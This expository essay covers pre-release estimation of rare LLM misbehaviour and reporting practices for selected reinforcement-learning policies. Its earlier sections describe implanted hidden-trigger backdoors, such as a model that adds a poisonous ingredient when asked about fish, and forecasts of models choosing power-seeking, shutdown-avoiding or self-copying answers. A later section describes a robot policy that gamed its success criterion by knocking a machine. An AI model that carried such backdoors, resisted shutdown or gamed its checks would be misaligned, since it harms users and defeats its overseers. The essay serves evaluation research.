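*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates how often a candidate model would misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove that model's last reply, have the candidate write a new one, and count undesired behaviours in the new replies. The resulting rate is closer to a mean over ordinary start states than a rate measured on the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

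OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions before release. According to a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where a behaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

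The method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times. OpenAI recommends adversarial tests for behaviours this rare.

The company also simulated the work of coding agents, using 120,000 recorded sessions of its own employees with GPT-5.4. Another language model imitated the tools' responses so that no commands ran on live systems. In this test, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. These were successive models rather than rival checkpoints from one pool, so the comparison does not show that a higher score led OpenAI to prefer a more misaligned candidate. Direct evidence that selection favours dangerous language models would require developers to publish rates of harmful behaviour for the checkpoints they rejected as well as the one they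 released, and none of these accounts reports both.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict behaviours too rare to appear in a test by extrapolating from prompts that come close to producing them. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the behaviour. For some outputs, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without having to observe the behaviour.

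Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

and they fit C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The quantity −log Q then falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter, when n grows tenfold. Two more tenfold steps reduce it to 3.9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.02. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts, although an evaluation of 1,000 prompts would probably never have shown it.

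Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the probability that the worst of 90,000 requests would elicit dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how often the instructions would make it choose the misaligned answer were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical model.

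Forecasts that are off by a factor of 11 can still warn that a problem will appear at scale, but they probably can't rank two checkpoints whose failure rates differ threefold. In a related experiment, the researchers used forecasts to predict which of two models would find the more effective harmful prompt for a given compute budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

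The forecasts also assume that users will send prompts like those in the evaluation, and that the most dangerous prompts continue the trend of the ten worst ones tested. A hidden trigger breaks that assumption. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied models that behave normally until the prompt contains a rare string or touches a certain topic. One gives safe recipes but adds a poisonous ingredient when the user asks for fish. If no evaluation prompt mentions fish, the measured probabilities may all be close to zero, and then the extrapolated ones will be too.

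Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a small add-on for each model that makes the model describe its own unusual behaviour. The add-ons detected all seven behaviours tested. The method requires access to the model's weights and fine-tuning data, which a developer choosing among its own checkpoints would have. But researchers had deliberately implanted these behaviours, so the results do not show how often ordinary reinforcement learning produces them, or whether the add-ons would detect them in that case.

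## Reporting the selection so that a reader can judge the risk

A published result usually condenses several training runs into one number, and a reader may not learn from it that some of the runs failed. Suppose a team trains the wheeled robot with 20 seeds and scores each final policy by its mean evaluation return. Seventeen policies score 100 and three score −500. The team could report the same 20 runs in any of these ways:

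| Reported figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Best seed | 100 |
| Average of the best five seeds | 100 |
| Median | 100 |
| Interquartile mean (average of the middle half) | 100 |
| Mean ± standard error | 10 ± 49 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 10 ± 220 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −500 and 100 |

The first four figures would be the same if no run had failed. The mean shows that something went wrong, but 20 mediocre policies scoring around 10 would give the same mean, and no policy here scored close to 10.

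An engineer who downloads the weights of one good policy can ignore the three failures, but one who trains the robot again has, going by these runs, about a 15% chance of a failure. Even a full list of the 20 scores would not show whether one of the good robots crashes once in 1,000 crossings, because each score is an average over episodes.

### Best seeds and averages of top runs

Reporting only the good runs is an old practice. The 2016 paper that introduced A3C, an influential algorithm in which several copies of an agent learn in parallel, plotted averages over its best runs. Such an average can overstate performance even when all the runs are equally good. If 50 scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the best five average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of all 50.

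*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) lists papers that reported the highest score reached at any point in training, or the highest across several runs. This practice can reverse a comparison between algorithms. CURL appeared better than DER at learning Atari games from two to three hours of play, but CURL's published scores came from a protocol of this kind. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

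In *SPIRE*, Zhou, Garg and colleagues (2024) combined a planning program, human demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train policies for nine simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained five seeds per method, ran each policy for 50 episodes, and plotted only the best seed. With only the best seed counted, SPIRE succeeded in 87.8% of episodes on average, compared with 52.9% for imitating the demonstrations and 37.6% for reinforcement learning without them.

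An appendix gives the mean and standard deviation over the five seeds for seven of the nine tasks. It also describes the runs that went wrong:

| Task | Mean success | Standard deviation | Failed seeds | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 88.0% | 26.8 | 40% | all 100% |
| Three Piece | 84.0% | 34.7 | 22% | at least 98% |
| Tool Hang | 54.0% | 46.8 | 0% and 6% | at least 82% |

For Tool Hang, in which the robot assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it, the main chart shows 94%.

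Zhou and colleagues explain that some policies suddenly drifted away from the demonstrated behaviour during training, and that five seeds are too few to measure how often this happens. They therefore compared runs in which it did not happen. Five seeds are indeed too few, since two failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. That uncertainty is a reason to print the range next to the 94%. A reader who looks only at the main chart will not suspect that two of the five Tool Hang policies were useless.

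Reporting the best seed instead of the mean can also change which training method looks better. Zhou and colleagues tried two practice schedules on Tool Hang. The "permissive" schedule lets the robot practise the second stage whenever it gets there, and the "sequential" one lets it do so only once it passes the first stage reliably. The permissive schedule produced the best single policy, but the sequential one gave much steadier results. The paper gives two averages for Tool Hang, 54.0% (standard deviation 46.8) and 74.4% (standard deviation 11.8), and the second is probably for the sequential schedule. If so, an engineer who can train five policies and keep the best should prefer the permissive schedule, while the sequential schedule is the better choice for a single run.

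### Error bars and smoothed curves

The standard error, s/√n for n runs with standard deviation s, shrinks as the team adds runs. With 2,000 runs and the same share of failures, the team would report the robot's result as 10 ± 5, even though 15% of the policies would still score −500. Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors at all. A band of one standard error acts as a low-confidence interval, containing the true mean only about two times in three.

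The standard deviation does not shrink in this way, but it can still mislead if the scores are lopsided. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained 100 runs of PPO and 100 of SAC, another standard algorithm, on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed with scores near zero, outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean.

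Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the gap between good and bad runs instead:

spread = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

On 21 tasks that all the compared algorithms could learn to some degree, this spread averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, an algorithm that plans with a learned model. The largest value in the supervised learning experiments was 5%. The measure is accurate only with a fair number of runs, and it can leave out failures that affect fewer than one run in 20.

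No summary can show a failure that did not occur in the reported runs. On PuddleWorld, a simple simulated task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these, in which case the estimated mean will be too high and the estimated spread too low. They needed about 20 runs to see the true variation and 30 to estimate the mean well.

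Averaging learning curves across runs can also hide how individual runs behaved. Tanaka and Mahmood show mean curves that follow a path no run took, because some runs succeeded and others failed. They suggest drawing every run faintly and highlighting the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

Many plots also smooth each curve over neighbouring checkpoints, which makes an erratic policy look steady. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured the variation between checkpoints in its own results. Over the last 20 checkpoints, a typical seed's return had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points under two versions of DQN, and at most 0.6 under the paper's own method. A smoothed curve is therefore a fair guide to any late checkpoint of the new method, but a DQN checkpoint could easily be 20 points below its smoothed curve.

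### What the interquartile mean is for

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean for comparing algorithms on dozens of tasks with only three to ten runs per task. They rescale the scores on each task, for example so that random play in Atari scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Then they pool the scores from all runs on all tasks, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.

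Agarwal and colleagues had good reasons to prefer the interquartile mean to the ordinary mean and the median. Two of the algorithms they compared scored above 50 on one Atari game, James Bond, which was enough to dominate an ordinary mean over 55 games. The median can hide failures, because an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. They also ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and found that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups can do. The interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals from the same runs.

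But the rule that discards an unusually high score on James Bond also discards very low ones. In the robot example, the team drops the five lowest scores, including all three of −500, and the five highest, leaving ten scores of 100. The interquartile mean would stay at 100 until six of the 20 runs failed.

Patterson and colleagues object to the interquartile mean because, they argue, dropping catastrophic runs ignores an algorithm's shortcomings. They observed rare runs of this kind with DQN in nearly every environment they tested. Some lunar landers flew off into space, and a few agents in a task with a cliff learned to jump off it at the start of every episode. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks, some of them trivial and others nearly impossible, and report that its designers intended it for that use.

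In fairness, Agarwal and colleagues never recommended printing it alone. They also recommend a performance profile, which plots the share of runs scoring above each value τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs)

For the robot, F(0) is 0.85, which clearly shows the failures. Another of their measures, the optimality gap, is the average shortfall from a target score, and it would be 90 for a target of 100. They also ask researchers to publish the result of every run.

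The interquartile mean therefore suits a researcher who wants to know how well an algorithm typically does across a set of tasks, but not an engineer about to deploy one policy. If the 20 scores came from 20 episodes of a single robot attempting the crossing, the interquartile mean would still be 100 even though the robot failed 15% of the time.

### Measuring the bad end

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed reporting the worst outcomes separately from the ordinary spread. For the spread, they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the worst outcomes, they use conditional value at risk:

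CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ the α-quantile of X]

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of the outcomes. The risky policy described earlier earns about 103 in an ordinary episode and −1,000 when it fails. If it fails in five of 1,000 test episodes, its worst ten episodes (1%) average about −450. Its worst 50 (5%) average about −7, because ordinary episodes dilute the failures. The safe policy averages 100 at both levels. The interquartile range is close to zero for both policies, so it does not distinguish them.

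Chan and colleagues apply these measures in three places. Across the episodes of one fixed policy, CVaR describes how badly a deployed robot might do. Across the final scores of several training runs, it describes the worst policies that the algorithm produces. Within a single run, it describes how sharply performance drops during training. For gradual losses, they first compute the drawdown, which is the distance below the best score so far:

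drawdown at time T = score at T − highest score up to T

If five successive checkpoints score 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70, no single step loses more than 5 points, but the drawdown reaches −20. A large drawdown means that the choice of checkpoint matters. Chan and colleagues note that unstable algorithms require more frequent checkpoints and evaluations to catch the peak. Each extra evaluation also adds another chance that the highest score is due to luck.

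One study tested five algorithms on simulated robots and four on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. This is mild evidence that ranking by typical return does not also rank by risk, although the study compared different algorithms rather than seeds of the same algorithm.

CVaR still depends on the failures that occurred during evaluation. If the risky policy completes 20 episodes without failing, its CVaR is about 103, better than the safe policy's.

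### Trading return against spread

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, offer a single score that an engineer could use to choose a policy:

LCB(π) = mean return − α × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the returns from their median. The user chooses α, the weight of the penalty for inconsistency. LCB stands for lower confidence bound, but because α is chosen freely, the score does not correspond to any particular confidence level.

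Suppose one robot earns 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 in five episodes, for a mean of 100 and a MAD of 20. Another earns 90, 92, 95, 98 and 100, for a mean of 95 and a MAD of 3. The first robot scores higher with α = 0, by 100 to 95, but the second scores higher with α = 1, by 92 to 80.

Flageat and colleagues found reversals like this in a simulation of a four-legged robot with random start positions. SAC had a mean return of 7,269, compared with 5,306 for an evolutionary method. With α set to 2,000, the evolutionary method scored higher, at 4,627 to SAC's 3,646. However, SAC's MAD was only 1.70, which is tiny compared with its mean return, and the order changes only when α is above roughly 1,400. It is doubtful that anyone should give up that much mean return for a slightly steadier one, so a report that uses this score has to state α, the mean return and the MAD.

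More seriously, the score can miss catastrophic failures. Flageat and colleagues motivate it with a breakfast robot. Policy A cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while policy B always cooks a fairly good one, and both have the same expected return. Suppose a superb breakfast earns 100, burnt eggs earn 0 and policy B always earns 85. Policy A's MAD is zero because 85% of its returns equal its median of 100, and policy B's is zero because its return never varies. The two policies therefore tie at every value of α, although the example was meant to show why users would prefer B.

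The burnt eggs don't affect the MAD because it is designed to resist outliers. Flageat and colleagues also report the standard deviation in an appendix. It would be 36 for policy A and zero for policy B, so a score that used it would favour B. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 episodes, reporting the number of crashes would be better.

### What recent papers disclose

Guidance on how many seeds to run is now stricter than common practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a survey, says it is standard to report the mean and standard deviation of 5 to 20 runs, but Patterson and colleagues consider five runs almost always too few for strong claims.

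Five papers from 2026 illustrate how widely reporting varies, but they do not show how common each practice is. *ToolSearcher* gives no error bars because they would take too much computing time. *RL-IF* uses at least three seeds and reports standard errors, which Patterson and colleagues advise against. *DyJR* uses three runs for its main comparison and labels its single-run experiments as such. *CIG* uses five seeds and reports the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals, which it calls the "community accepted way". *Fuz-RL*, which is about safe reinforcement learning, evaluates ten seeds over ten episodes and reports standard deviations. Even if that means ten episodes for each seed, 100 episodes would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

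Several of the papers include a completed conference checklist, with questions on whether the authors report error bars and explain how they chose hyperparameters. Neither question covers how they chose a seed or a checkpoint, so authors can answer yes to both and still show only their best policy.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) goes further than the checklist. It lists its eight seeds by number and states that its intervals cover variation between episodes but not between seeds. It also discloses that the policy for its main comparison was picked after the results were seen, so a reader can discount that comparison.

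*What Broke & Why* accepts a single seed when the variation within one trial is small enough to bound the result, but not for a claim that a training method helps or is stable. By the same reasoning, a team that has already chosen a policy and wants to know how often it fails should run more episodes of that policy rather than training more seeds.

### A list for reporting a selected policy

A reader who wants to judge the risk of a selected policy needs seven things:

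- **The number of candidates**, counting every seed, checkpoint and hyperparameter setting that the team compared, including the discarded ones.
- **The selection rule**, with the tie-break and any limit on cost.
- **The evaluation episodes per candidate**, with their start states, their time limit and whether the policy acted deterministically.
- **The fresh test episodes** for the selected policy, with their mean next to the selection score.
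- **The result of every seed**, because an average can conceal a useless one, as with the drone method whose ten seeds were safe in 70% of episodes overall although one seed was never safe.
- **The worst episode**, described in words as well as by its return.
- **The number of failures**, with a definition of failure and an upper confidence limit.

If failures are rare and the n episodes are independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after no failures, 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. A robot that crashed once in 1,000 fresh episodes could therefore have a crash rate of up to about 0.47%. The same kind of limit works for seeds. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* ran 50 seeds per method and reports that, where none of a method's seeds learned to reach a later stage of the task, up to 7.1% of new seeds might.

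The episode time limit belongs on the list because a short limit can hide how badly a policy performs. Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm on Mountain Car with episodes limited to 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits cut off the worst results, which raised the mean and made the runs look more alike.

The table applies the list to SPIRE's result on Tool Hang.

| Item | What Zhou and colleagues report |
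|---|---|
| Candidates | Five seeds per method; nothing about checkpoints |
| Selection rule | Highest success rate, with ties decided by average number of steps |
| Evaluation episodes | 50 per policy |
| Fresh test episodes | None |
| Every seed | Two failed seeds at 0% and 6%, the rest at 82% or more |
| Worst episode | Not described |
| Failures | 94% success, so three in 50; no upper limit |

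A reader can fill some of the gaps. If the lowest of the three successful seeds scored 82%, the published mean of 54.0% and best score of 94% imply that the remaining one scored 88%. Three failures in 50 episodes give an upper limit of about 15% on the best seed's failure rate, though the true limit is somewhat higher because the same episodes were used to choose which seed to show. The three successful policies may be equally good. If each had a true success rate of 88%, scores over 50 episodes would have a standard error of 4.6 points, so chance alone could easily produce a spread from 82% to 94%. The policy that scored 94% would then be expected to score about 88% on fresh episodes.

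Readers cannot work out from the numbers what counts as a failure. On the Coffee task, Zhou and colleagues noticed that a policy trained without demonstrations closed the lid by knocking the coffee machine with the robot's arm, which could damage the machine or endanger a person. The episode still counts as a success. Such policies were also faster, averaging 15 steps per successful episode, compared with 38 for SPIRE.

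Four of SPIRE's own five Coffee seeds tied at 100%, so the chart shows the one that took the fewest steps on average. If one of the four had learned to knock the lid shut, it would probably have been the fastest and been chosen. There is no sign that this happened. SPIRE penalises departures from the demonstrations, and the policy in the published pictures closes the lid with its fingers. But a reader can't rule it out, because the paper doesn't count hard knocks separately from failures to make coffee.
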